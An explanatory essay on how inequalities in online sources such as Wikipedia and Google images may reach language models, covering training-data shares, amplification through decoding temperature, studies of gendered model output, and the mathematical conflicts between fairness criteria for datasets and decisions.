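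## How do inequalities online reach AI systems?

Suppose a language model lists ten physicists and nine of them are men. Women are about 11% of the physicists in Wikidata, so the list nearly matches the database. The match doesn't prove that the model learned the imbalance from Wikidata or Wikipedia, because it could have arisen in several ways.

The imbalances in the list and the database may have a common cause. For generations, universities kept most women out of physics, and newspapers, textbooks and encyclopedias all recorded the result. If so, a model trained only on newspapers would produce much the same list. Researchers could test this by training a model without any text from the platform and checking whether the imbalance remains.

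Transmission is the stronger claim that the model's list would change if the platform's articles did. The clearest evidence would come from editing the articles, training an otherwise identical model on the new version and comparing the two models. A method that needs no retraining is to find a quirk unique to the platform and check whether the model repeats it.

Bias amplification means that a system's output is more skewed than the data it learned from. To show it, researchers have to count the same thing in the training data and in the output. Comparing the output with employment figures isn't enough, because the training data may already be more skewed than those figures.

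These explanations can all be true at once. Suppose men are 60% of a country's doctors, 70% of the doctors in the training text, and 90% of the doctors in a model's stories. The writers of the text added 10 percentage points to men's actual share, and the model added another 20.

Many studies find a parallel without testing any of these explanations. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for persuasive messages and changed only the recipient's gender. Llama 3.3 mentioned careers and skills when inviting a brother to learn a language, but quality time together when inviting a sister. When a separate model compared each pair of messages, those from all 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were warmer towards women and more direct with men. This fits what linguists have written about how society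 teaches women and men to speak, but Pauli and colleagues did not examine any training text, so their results can't show where the pattern came from or whether the models exaggerate it.

### How much of the training text is Wikipedia?

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The few who publish a breakdown by source report very different shares for Wikipedia. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a model built to analyse text rather than write it, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes small models built for an experiment.

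| Training mixture | Total tokens | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 6 trillion | 0.04%, including Wikibooks |
| *UltraBERT* | 2 trillion | 0.5% |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | 60 billion | 6.0% |

The 0.04% is about one token in 2,400, but Wikipedia's influence is probably greater because developers often give it extra weight. UltraBERT's developers repeated Wikipedia 2.33 times during training and their main collection of web pages only 1.17 times. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which follows a recipe from the chip company Nvidia, divides pretraining into a first phase that uses a broad mixture of sources and a second that concentrates on "higher-quality" ones such as Wikipedia and academic writing. The Olmo developers also prefer to save small but valuable sources for a later stage. Web pages that copy or paraphrase Wikipedia also add to its influence,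 but a breakdown by source counts them as web text.

Even if we knew Wikipedia's exact share of the training data, we wouldn't know how much a model's answers depend on it. Millions of pages mention doctors, so Wikipedia can add little to what a model learns about doctors in general. But a little-known physicist's Wikipedia article may be most of the training text about her. If so, missing biographies would affect models' answers about particular women more than their stereotypes about whole professions.

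Outsiders can't make even this rough estimate for the best-known commercial models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) point out that restricted access to commercial training data has held back attempts to trace a model's bias to its sources.

Some older research found that gender patterns in Wikipedia influenced word embeddings and programs that extract facts from text, according to *Assessing Gender Bias in Wikipedia* (Falenska and Çetinoğlu, 2021). In their own study of article titles, Falenska and Çetinoğlu found 4,438 topics in English that had a general article and an article marked as being about women, but no article marked as being about men. For example, "Finland women's national football team" exists alongside "Finland national football team", which covers the men's team. Another 155 topics had a general article and one marked as being about men, but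 none marked as being about women.

A model that takes "footballer" to mean a man could have learned this from such Wikipedia titles. But sports reporters also say "the national team" when they mean the men's team, so we can't tell which source the model learned it from.

### Looking up facts and pages

Wikidata reaches AI systems mainly by a different route. It is not named among the nine sources in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* or the eight categories in *Nemotron-CC-Math*. Developers can turn its entries into sentences for training, but a program can also query the database directly while answering a question. There is no public information on how often the leading chatbots rely on either method.

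A program that queries a database directly reproduces the database's gaps, because it can't return a person who has no entry. It can also turn a gap into a false statement. For example, a program that counted the sexual orientations recorded in Wikidata would report that only a quarter of people are heterosexual.

Many chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the user's question before they answer, which is called retrieval. It is easier to test whether inequalities online reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval than through pretraining, because a researcher can run the same question with and without a given page. Corrections also take effect faster. If an editor corrects an article in the morning, a chatbot that retrieves it that afternoon can give the corrected answer without retraining.

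*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four search engines that write their own answers, sending each one 712 queries about politics, health and the environment. Of the 2,848 answers, 91.2% cited sources, about nine each on average. The citations were concentrated on some websites, with a Gini index of 0.68, where 0 means that every site gets the same number of citations and 1 means that a single site gets them all. An omission on a heavily cited site can therefore affect many answers. The index doesn't identify those sites, so it doesn't show how much these search engines depend on Wikipedia. The answers without citations may have come from what the models learned in training.

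### Why a model can exaggerate

Suppose 70% of the doctors in a training text are men, and a model has to choose a pronoun for a doctor in a sentence that gives no other clue to gender. A model that has learned the text well gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" a probability of 0.3. If it always picks the more likely pronoun, it writes "he" every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it writes "he" 70% of the time. Always picking the more likely pronoun therefore amplifies the imbalance in the data, even though the model has learned the same probabilities in both cases.

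Amplification can raise a model's measured accuracy. If 70% of doctors are men, always guessing "he" is right 70% of the time. Guessing "he" for a random 70% of doctors and "she" for the rest is right only 58% of the time, because it correctly labels 49% of all doctors as men (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% as women (0.3 × 0.3). A developer who compares the two versions by accuracy alone will choose the one that never calls a doctor "she".

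Most chatbots do something in between. A setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour more likely words. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and rescaling gives "he" a probability of about 0.84.

| Temperature | How often the model writes "he" |
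|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

A company can make its chatbot's output more or less skewed by changing how the model chooses words, without changing the data or retraining the model. Correcting the training text to match the real share of men and women in a profession wouldn't prevent this skew. If 60% of doctors are men and the training text reflects that, a model that always chooses the likeliest word still writes only "he" for doctors.

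### Measurements of amplification

The first measurement came from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used a collection of about 60,000 pictures labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and the person doing it. They trained a program to predict both labels, then compared the share of men for each activity in the training labels with the share in its predictions for new pictures.

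Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures but 16% in the predictions. Their share fell from 40% to 12% for serving and rose from 88% to 100% for tuning (as in tuning an instrument). These are extreme cases. The average amplification was 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points for activities where one gender had at least 70% of the training pictures. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the new pictures had the same gender balance as the training pictures, which is reasonable because both came from the same collection.

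Thaler and colleagues looked for the same effect in OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, which had published all of its pretraining text. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted words such as "he" and "she" in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. They then had three versions of the model complete sentences or answer questions about each occupation, and collected over three million responses.

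Before post-training, the model's responses followed its training text closely and leaned slightly further towards men. This is better evidence that inequalities in the text reach the model than a comparison with employment figures, because Thaler and colleagues examined the text the model had learned from. It is still a correlation, and it applies to the whole collection of text, not to Wikipedia alone. After post-training, the model wrote about women more often but still linked each gender with stereotypical jobs.

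Post-training can move a model far from its data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked Olmo 3, a newer model from the same institute, to write short life stories of people in 15 occupations, without specifying their gender. They tested the model before post-training and after each of its three stages. The odds that the character was a woman rose to 2.31 times their original level after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. For an occupation where half of the original model's stories were about women, a 3.14-fold increase in the odds would raise that share to 76%.

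The first of these stages trains the model on about 2.1 million example answers. Words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men in these examples, but most mentions of the 15 occupations concerned men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the shift. They had to word the request differently for the original model, which can't follow instructions, so the wording may explain some of the first jump. It can't explain the later rises, but those are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

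The output moved away from the male majority in the text about those jobs, so this isn't amplification in the usual sense. But the stereotypes remained. The model made women more common in almost every occupation while keeping the occupations in much the same order, with carpenters still the least likely to be women and secretaries the most likely. Raising the temperature made female characters less common, as the calculation above predicts for a model that favours women.

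Some comparisons of AI output with human writing can't show whether models amplify bias, because they measure the size of a difference but not its direction. *Bias of AI-generated content* compared news articles written by older models with articles from *The New York Times* and Reuters. The share of gendered words that referred to men differed from the originals by an average of about 15 percentage points for ChatGPT and 32 for GPT-2. These are absolute differences, so a shift toward balance would raise the average as much as an equal shift away from it. The original articles also weren't a measure of the models' training data.

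### When the internet is more skewed than society

If online content is more skewed than the society it describes, accurate recording of that society can't fully explain the skew. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" or "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the gender of the faces. For the 685 occupations they could match with official American figures, the average gender balance was equivalent to 54% men in the workforce and 57.5% in the images.

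They also measured gender in news text, using word embeddings, and found no average lean towards either gender for the same occupations. This doesn't show that news text is fairer than the workforce, because zero means different things on the image and text scales. The image scale is a share of faces, while the text scale runs from the most female to the most male category in the collection. The text scale doesn't affect the finding that men make up a larger share of people in Google's images than in the workforce.

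Age provides a clearer test, because American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women consistently looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos. In photographs of celebrities of known age, women were on average 3.3 years younger than men on Wikipedia and 6.5 years younger on the film site IMDb. Language models had a similar association. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social category was linked with men, the more strongly it was linked with old age (correlation 0.87).

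ChatGPT repeated the pattern when it wrote CVs. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, it produced about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When it then rated the CVs, it gave older men higher marks. It can't have learned the age gap from an accurate description of the workforce, a common cause of bias, because the workforce has no such gap. The people who choose photographs, write web pages or rate a chatbot's answers may all associate women with youth, so the study doesn't prove that ChatGPT learned this association from any particular site.

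In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) extend this work from people to concepts. They took about 103,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) and measured how close each one was to words such as "he" or "she" in 12 language models, most of which represent text as numbers and don't hold conversations. In all 12, more abstract terms had more male associations. Among terms for acts of communication, for example, "justify" and "condone" were abstract and had male associations, while "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and had female ones.

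The average correlation between male association and concreteness was −0.174. This is weak, as one measure accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other, but it held in nearly every subject area and in several other languages. One possible reason is that Google's pictures for abstract words are more likely to include people, and 67% of the faces in all the pictures were male.

Guilbeault and Desikan's data show that language models link abstract words with male-associated ones about as strongly as people do, although the two researchers warn that AI could amplify the pattern. When people said the first words that came to mind, abstract prompts drew more male-associated replies, with an average correlation of −0.18. On the same task, the correlations were −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral, so only Llama 3 showed a slightly stronger link than people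 did.

### Asking a model and having it write

The same model can look accurate in one test and skewed in another. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. The researchers asked eight models the same questions, then had them write scripts and other media about someone doing each job or task.

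Models' direct answers agreed well with the survey. Averaged over the 22 roles, five general-purpose models put men at 44% when asked directly, but 66% of the characters they wrote were male. For cooks, the figures were 16% and 79%. Earlier research puts men at about 75% of the characters in film and television, so the models may have learned this pattern from the media rather than lacking information about who does the work. The only evidence for this is the resemblance, though, and the 44% depends on an assumption about how to turn answers such as "most often done by men" into percentages. The models also wrote at a temperature of 0.3, which would turn a 70% preference for "he" into 94% if the character's gender depended on a single choice of word.

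A more direct clue comes from comparing UlizaLlama3, made for Kenya, with N-ATLaS, made for Nigeria. The two models share a basic design and a similar method of adapting it to local languages. In its writing, N-ATLaS shifted strongly towards men, while UlizaLlama3 shifted slightly towards women. UlizaLlama3's extra training came from conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers. This may explain the difference, but the models also differ in other respects, including language.

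The size of the shift towards men depended heavily on language. Outside the United States, it was small and not statistically significant when the request was in English, but four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili. There was no effect in Hausa. Kazemi and colleagues think the setting, the language and the way researchers identify a character's gender explain why other studies, using English stories, find women overrepresented. Saying that a model "favours men" is therefore not very informative without specifying the task and the language.

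The way a question is asked can also make a model appear to amplify an inequality. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, 30 times for each of 62 places such as a kitchen or a garage, whether men or women were more likely to be found there. Most models gave lopsided answers for nearly every place, and the paper reports that their bias greatly exceeds the few real-world figures available. But if 60% of the people in kitchens are women, "women" is the correct answer all 30 times, so a model that always gives it may still have an accurate idea of the proportions.

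Su and colleagues also looked for the associations at different stages of development. In a large collection of web text, words for women appeared disproportionately with private spaces. Two reward models, which score answers during post-training, preferred women in kitchens and men in garages. Post-training can therefore reinforce a stereotype as well as weaken it. But the web text, reward models and chatbots were not all part of one system, and Su and colleagues say their results show trends, not causes.

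### What happens when the output goes back online?

If people publish what models write, later models can learn from it. Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 sentences about doctors, 700 of them with "he". If the model always picks the most likely pronoun, it adds another 1,000 sentences, all with "he". The next model's training text has "he" in 1,700 of 2,000 sentences, or 85%. After another round, the figure is 2,700 of 3,000, or 90%.

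The loop can also leave the share unchanged or lower it. A model that samples in proportion to its training text would keep the share at about 70%. A model that writes about women more often than its training text does, as Olmo 3 did, could lower it. If such a model used "he" in 400 of its 1,000 sentences, the share would fall to 55%. The result also depends on how much machine-written text developers let into the next collection and how much human writing they keep.

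Part of this loop is already routine, because developers can train on a model's output before it reaches the web. *Nemotron-CC-Math* lists synthetic data, or program-generated text, among its eight categories of training material. One of the OLMo versions that Thaler and colleagues tested had learned from preferences taken from another model. These examples don't show that inequalities grow from one generation of models to the next. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same bias through several rounds of training.

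AI-written encyclopedias could make the loop harder to see. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, consists of articles by its language model Grok, some of them adapted from Wikipedia. A chatbot that finds the same claim on both sites may treat it as independently confirmed. People missing from Wikipedia could also be missing from Grokipedia, even though it seems to be a separate source. But an automated encyclopedia could also cover people whom Wikipedia's volunteers have not written about, if its developers gave it sources that mention them. No study discussed here has measured either effect on the gaps in coverage.

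Machine translation can also contribute to this feedback loop. A Wikipedia page brings its subject more press coverage, as Venus found for economists, so a tool that helps editors translate existing biographies can give people who are already famous a further advantage. Translation can also add errors. If a program picks the wrong pronoun when translating a Turkish biography into English and no editor notices, the mistake becomes part of the text that later models learn from.

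Researchers have also measured how online content affects people. In a 2024 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 423 Americans looked up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images had stronger gender associations afterward than those who searched for text. In a 2025 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened participants' association of women with youth and changed whom they preferred to hire.

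Those preferences could affect whom employers hire and whom journalists write about, which could in turn affect what later models learn. The experiments recorded what people believed after searching, but not what they later wrote or whom they hired, so they don't show whether this happens.

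## What would count as fair data?

Guilbeault and colleagues found that men make up a larger share of Google's pictures of occupations than of the workforce. Correcting the pictures would require a target. This could be men's actual share of the workforce, 50%, or the unknown share they would have if employers had never discriminated against women. People who agree that data need fixing can still disagree about which target to choose.

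### Four targets for one dataset

Suppose the sales company gives 1,000 people a six-month trial and records who meets a sales quota. Of these, 900 belong to group A, the town's ethnic majority, and 100 to group B, a minority. According to the records, 450 people in group A (50%) and 20 in group B (20%) met the quota.

Bs are 30% of the town's population but only 15% of the people with sales experience. A researcher estimates that if schools and employers had always treated the groups alike, Bs would be 25% of the people with sales experience, and both groups would meet the quota equally often. The 25% estimate is below 30% because many Bs are still children. The company could use any of these figures to rebuild its dataset, keeping the total at 1,000 files.

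| Version of the dataset | Files on As | Files on Bs | As who met the quota | Bs who met the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 900 | 100 | 450 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| Match the population | 700 | 300 | 350 (50%) | 60 (20%) |
| Match the qualified pool | 850 | 150 | 425 (50%) | 30 (20%) |
| Represent the groups equally | 500 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 100 (20%) |
| Remove the effects of injustice | 750 | 250 | 375 (50%) | 125 (50%) |

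Each version suits a different purpose. Matching the population makes sense for a product that everyone in the town will use, such as speech recognition. The qualified pool is the natural baseline for judging the company's own recruitment, as published sources are for judging Wikipedia's editors. Equal representation gives a model enough examples of Bs to learn from, whatever their share of the town.

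Only the version without injustice changes how often Bs succeed. In the others, a model is trained on more Bs but still learns that 80% of them miss the quota. To change that figure, the company has to rely on an estimate of how often Bs would have succeeded without injustice, and someone who blames the gap on something else will reject that estimate.

Developers of image generators face the same choice when a user asks for "a doctor" without describing the doctor. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) tests a method that steers a generator towards a mix of skin tones chosen by the user or a language model. The paper avoids calling the method "fair" and measures only how closely the pictures match the chosen mix, because people may reasonably disagree about which mix is right.

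A general aim such as "show more minorities" doesn't specify what share each group should have. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) describes one way to set a corrective target, which is to multiply each group's share of the population by a weight and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With a weight of 1.5 for Bs and 1 for As, the Bs' share rises from 30% to 39%. With a weight of 2, it rises to 46%. Whoever picks the weight has to state and defend which groups should benefit, by how much and for what purpose. Anyone who uses population shares as the target has to do the same, because being easier to look up doesn't make those shares more neutral.

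### Three tests of a model's decisions

Researchers also judge data by the decisions that a model makes after learning from them. Suppose the company's model recommends some new applicants and rejects the rest. Three widely used tests compare its results for As and Bs:

- Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, means that the model recommends the same share of each group.
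- Equal error rates means that the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share it recommends among applicants who would miss the quota. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share it rejects among those who would meet it. The equal-opportunity requirement in Blum and Stangl's work covers only the second kind of mistake.
- Calibration means that a score has the same meaning in both groups. If the model gives some applicants a 70% chance of meeting the quota, 70% of the As and 70% of the Bs among them should meet it.

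For yes-or-no recommendations, the closest equivalent of calibration is predictive parity. It compares groups by their positive predictive value (PPV), the share of recommended applicants who would meet the quota. If the PPV is 80% for As and 50% for Bs, a manager choosing between a recommended A and a recommended B has a reason to prefer the A.

All three tests sound reasonable. But suppose that 1,000 As and 1,000 Bs apply and would succeed at the rates in the original records, and that the model has the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups.

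| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would meet the quota | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Would miss the quota | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An applicant from group A who would miss the quota is four times as likely to get the job as one from group B who would miss it. The model passes predictive parity and fails the other two tests.

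### Why the tests conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is unavoidable. The quantities in the table obey a simple formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who would meet the quota. The derivation starts with the applicants whom the model correctly recommends, who make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the model wrongly recommends (1 − PPV)/PPV others, or one for every four when the PPV is 0.8. Multiplying these two figures gives the wrong recommendations as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p turns this into a share of the applicants who would miss the quota, which is the false positive rate.

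For As, p is 0.5, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For Bs, p is 0.2, so the rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If the PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. So when the base rates differ, the false positive rates do too, except in trivial cases such as a model that never makes a false positive.

Chouldechova applied the formula to COMPAS, the program that ProPublica had called biased against Black defendants. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Among 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal false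 negative rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones.

The group with the higher base rate suffers from this imbalance in court but benefits from it in hiring, where a false positive gives someone a job.

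Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't.

A little algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Let y be a group's average score among applicants who would meet the quota, and x its average score among those who would miss it. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For As this means x = 1 − y, and for Bs it means x = 0.25 × (1 − y). So x and y can be the same in both groups only if prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0) or the base rates are equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are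 produced, so it also applies to managers who rate applicants by hand.

The conflict is less severe if small differences are acceptable. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same PPV for both groups and its false positive rate for Black defendants were lowered to the white rate, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Many better options exist if the PPVs can differ slightly. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models could often satisfy several criteria at once if small violations were allowed, especially when the models were more accurate. The paper also shows that the conflict need not arise when a model predicts a quantity, such as an average performance review, instead of a yes or no. In an artificial example, imperfect predictions pass both kinds of test even though the groups have different averages.

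### Why resampling doesn't remove the conflict

Since the conflict disappears when base rates are equal, the company might try to equalise them in its training data. Its data on Bs contain 20 successes and 80 failures. If it includes each success four times, the Bs have 80 of each, and their base rate in the data rises to 50%, the same as the As'.

Suppose the CVs separate good sellers from bad ones equally well in both groups, an assumption not made in the table above. A model trained on the new files might then have a false negative rate of 20%, a false positive rate of 20% and a PPV of 80% for both groups. If the company tests the model on files resampled in the same way, it passes all three tests.

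Then 1,000 real Bs apply, and only 200 of them would meet the quota. Copying files has not changed what successful and unsuccessful Bs look like, so the error rates stay the same. The model recommends 160 of the 200 who would succeed and 160 of the 800 who would not. Only half of the recommended Bs meet the quota, compared with 80% of the recommended As. The selection rates are 32% for Bs and 50% for As. These gaps depend on the base rate among the applicants, which the company can't change by copying files.

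For this reason, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, always measure fairness in the true population, whatever data a model learned from. They study models that don't see which group a person belongs to, and work out what happens when developers add artificial examples of successful Bs until the base rates match. With base rates of 50% for As and 20% for Bs, an applicant's predicted odds of success rise by a factor of 1 + 3 × s, where s is the Bs' share of the successful people with the same features. The odds quadruple if all of those people are Bs, which raises a predicted chance of 20% to 50%, and stay the same if none are. As who resemble successful Bs also get higher scores.

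Ma and colleagues prove that this kind of balancing can narrow the gap in false negative rates under certain conditions, one of which is that Bs are overrepresented among the successful people who fall just below the model's cutoff. Perfect balance isn't always best, so they also propose a method that tries different amounts of artificial data and compares the results on real records. Resampling can therefore be worthwhile even though it can't satisfy every test, but the comparison only helps if the real records are accurate.

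### Two assumptions that fit the same records

In the original file, 20 of the 100 Bs met the quota, but any of three histories could have produced that record. Perhaps only 20 Bs met it. Perhaps 50 did, as many as among the As, but managers credited the sales of 30 of them to colleagues. Or perhaps 30 did, and managers hid 10 of the successes.

If 30 of the Bs with a failure on record have the same qualifications as successful As, their labels may be wrong, or those qualifications may help Bs less with the town's customers. We can't tell which from the CVs. More trials with the same managers would only repeat the pattern.

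Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know from what it can measure. A college may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire about it. Nobody can observe the quality itself, so anyone who calls a procedure fair has to assume something about how the measurements relate to that quality. The paper names two common assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the data show people roughly as they are. "We're all equal" means that the groups have much the same abilities, so large differences in the data must come from distortion.

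These assumptions require different procedures. If the records are accurate, the company should treat people with similar records alike, because equalising selection rates would mean passing over some As for Bs who are less likely to succeed. If the groups are equal and the records are distorted, equalising selection rates is the better rule, because treating similar records alike would mean rejecting capable Bs. Friedler and colleagues prove that each procedure fails under the other assumption.

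Evidence from outside the file can still make one assumption more plausible. The company could ask its customers who sold them the goods. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for Black students. Such checks are harder in criminal justice, where the records show arrests rather than crimes. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that two groups could reoffend equally often while the police arrest one of them more often for the same crime. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 the American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people whose records show no new offence had committed one. If the police catch one group's offenders more often, the base rates of 51% and 39% are wrong too.

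"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim, which checking the records can't refute. On this view, the groups may differ today, but the difference comes from circumstances beyond people's control, such as bad schools, and shouldn't count against them. Two colleges can therefore agree on every fact about an applicant and still want different data, because one wants to reward achievement at 18 and the other wants to reward the potential people were born with.

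### When biased data can be corrected

If the company accepts "we're all equal", it can repair the features as Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) do in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They leave the labels alone and replace each person's score with one that depends only on the person's rank within their own group.

In their invented example, women average 550 on the SAT with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. The order within each group stays the same, but nobody can tell men from women by their scores, so a model that uses only these scores can't select them at different rates. A company can also repair the scores partially. Moving them halfway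 would give the man 562.5.

Feldman and colleagues tested how much useful information survives repair. They measured a model's accuracy separately for people with and without the outcome, then averaged the two, so guessing scores 50%. On a set of American income records, a full repair by gender lowered this score only from about 74% to 72%. On German credit records, a full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. These scores measure agreement with the old labels, so if the labels are prejudiced, some of the lost accuracy came only from reproducing that prejudice.

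The method works only on numerical features, and it repairs each one separately. Combinations of features can still reveal which group someone belongs to, for example if people with high grades tend to have long experience in group A but short experience in group B. The method also assumes that the top tenth of one group is as good as the top tenth of the other.

Removing every trace of group membership from data can make it useless for prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, features that reveal nothing about group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, can't predict the outcome at all. Suppose 50% of As and 20% of Bs succeed, and in both groups a share u of successful applicants and a share v of unsuccessful ones have a marketing degree. Then 0.5u + 0.5v of As and 0.2u + 0.8v of Bs have the degree. For the degree to reveal nothing about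 group overall, these two shares must be equal, which requires u to equal v. But then the degree doesn't help predict who will succeed.

Blum and Stangl's equal-opportunity requirement recovered the correct rule in an earlier example with wrong labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that it also leads to the best rule even if many of B's successes are missing from the data, or if some are missing and others are mislabeled.

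The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The records of group A are accurate.
- Both groups have the same true base rate, and the best possible rule is wrong equally often in each.
- Within group B, whether a success goes missing or gets the wrong label is a matter of chance.
- Group A is large enough, and the outcome is predictable enough. If Bs are at most a third of the population, it is enough for the best rule to be wrong less than a quarter of the time.
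- The supply of data is unlimited.

Even the more general version in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* assumes that the most accurate rule is fair in the true population.

Blum and Stangl also compare this method with a data-only remedy, which gives B's recorded successes more weight until B's base rate matches A's. It works if successes have only gone missing or only been mislabelled. But matching base rates doesn't guarantee fair data when a file has both missing records and wrong labels, because the two faults can cancel out in the totals. In a version of their example, 60 of 240 Bs are successful, the same 25% as among As. Two-thirds of the 180 failures go missing, leaving 60, and managers record half of the 60 successes as failures. The file now has 120 Bs, with 30 recorded as successes, which is again 25%, so the remedy changes nothing. But half of the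 successful Bs have the wrong label, so a model matches equally many labels whether it accepts only the successful Bs or rejects all Bs.

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) call a dataset's distribution ideal if the best model for it is exactly fair, whatever weight is given to each kind of mistake. They work out exactly what this requires for a single feature that follows a bell curve, such as a test score, when fairness means equal opportunity. Three things must be the same in both groups: the gap between the average scores of successful and unsuccessful people, measured in standard deviations; the ratio between the spreads of their scores; and the base rate of success. They then look for the ideal distribution closest to the real one.

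This definition of fair data is precise, but the guarantee holds only for people who fit the ideal distribution. The company could adjust new applicants' test scores as it did the old ones, but not how many of those applicants will meet the quota.

### Fair decisions about unequal groups

Suppose the 20% is correct and a model predicts every applicant's performance perfectly. It recommends 500 of 1,000 As and 200 of 1,000 Bs. It makes no errors in either group, and everyone it recommends succeeds, so it passes tests of error rates and calibration. But if Bs do worse because they went to worse schools or because managers give As the best territories, Bs lose jobs because of those disadvantages even though the model is perfectly accurate.

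Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that researchers run into this problem because they look only at the moment of decision, an approach he calls formal fairness. Under his alternative, substantive fairness, reformers first ask whether the difference between the groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, they should reduce the difference itself or the harm that unfavorable decisions cause. Only then should they ask whether an algorithm would help, and it may not.

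For defendants awaiting trial, reducing the difference could mean improving access to education and housing, which lowers crime. Reducing the harm could mean offering high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them. Green reports that several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and have observed no increase in reoffending.

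Green's proposals don't fully justify the word "escaping" in his title. While base rates differ, any imperfect score must still fail one of the tests, and judges have to decide cases before better schools can narrow the difference. His proposals make that failure matter less, or remove its cause over time, but they give judges little help in choosing a cutoff now. He does accept that formal tests are appropriate where neither the difference in base rates nor the decision reflects a hierarchy.

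His central point, that base rates can change, has some mathematical support. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies people who decide whether to comply with a rule after seeing how it will treat them. It proves that a rule can then satisfy both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups face different costs. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if people's responses equalize the base rates. The model is a better fit for choices such as whether to commit a crime than for schooling, which applicants can't redo when an employer changes its hiring rule.

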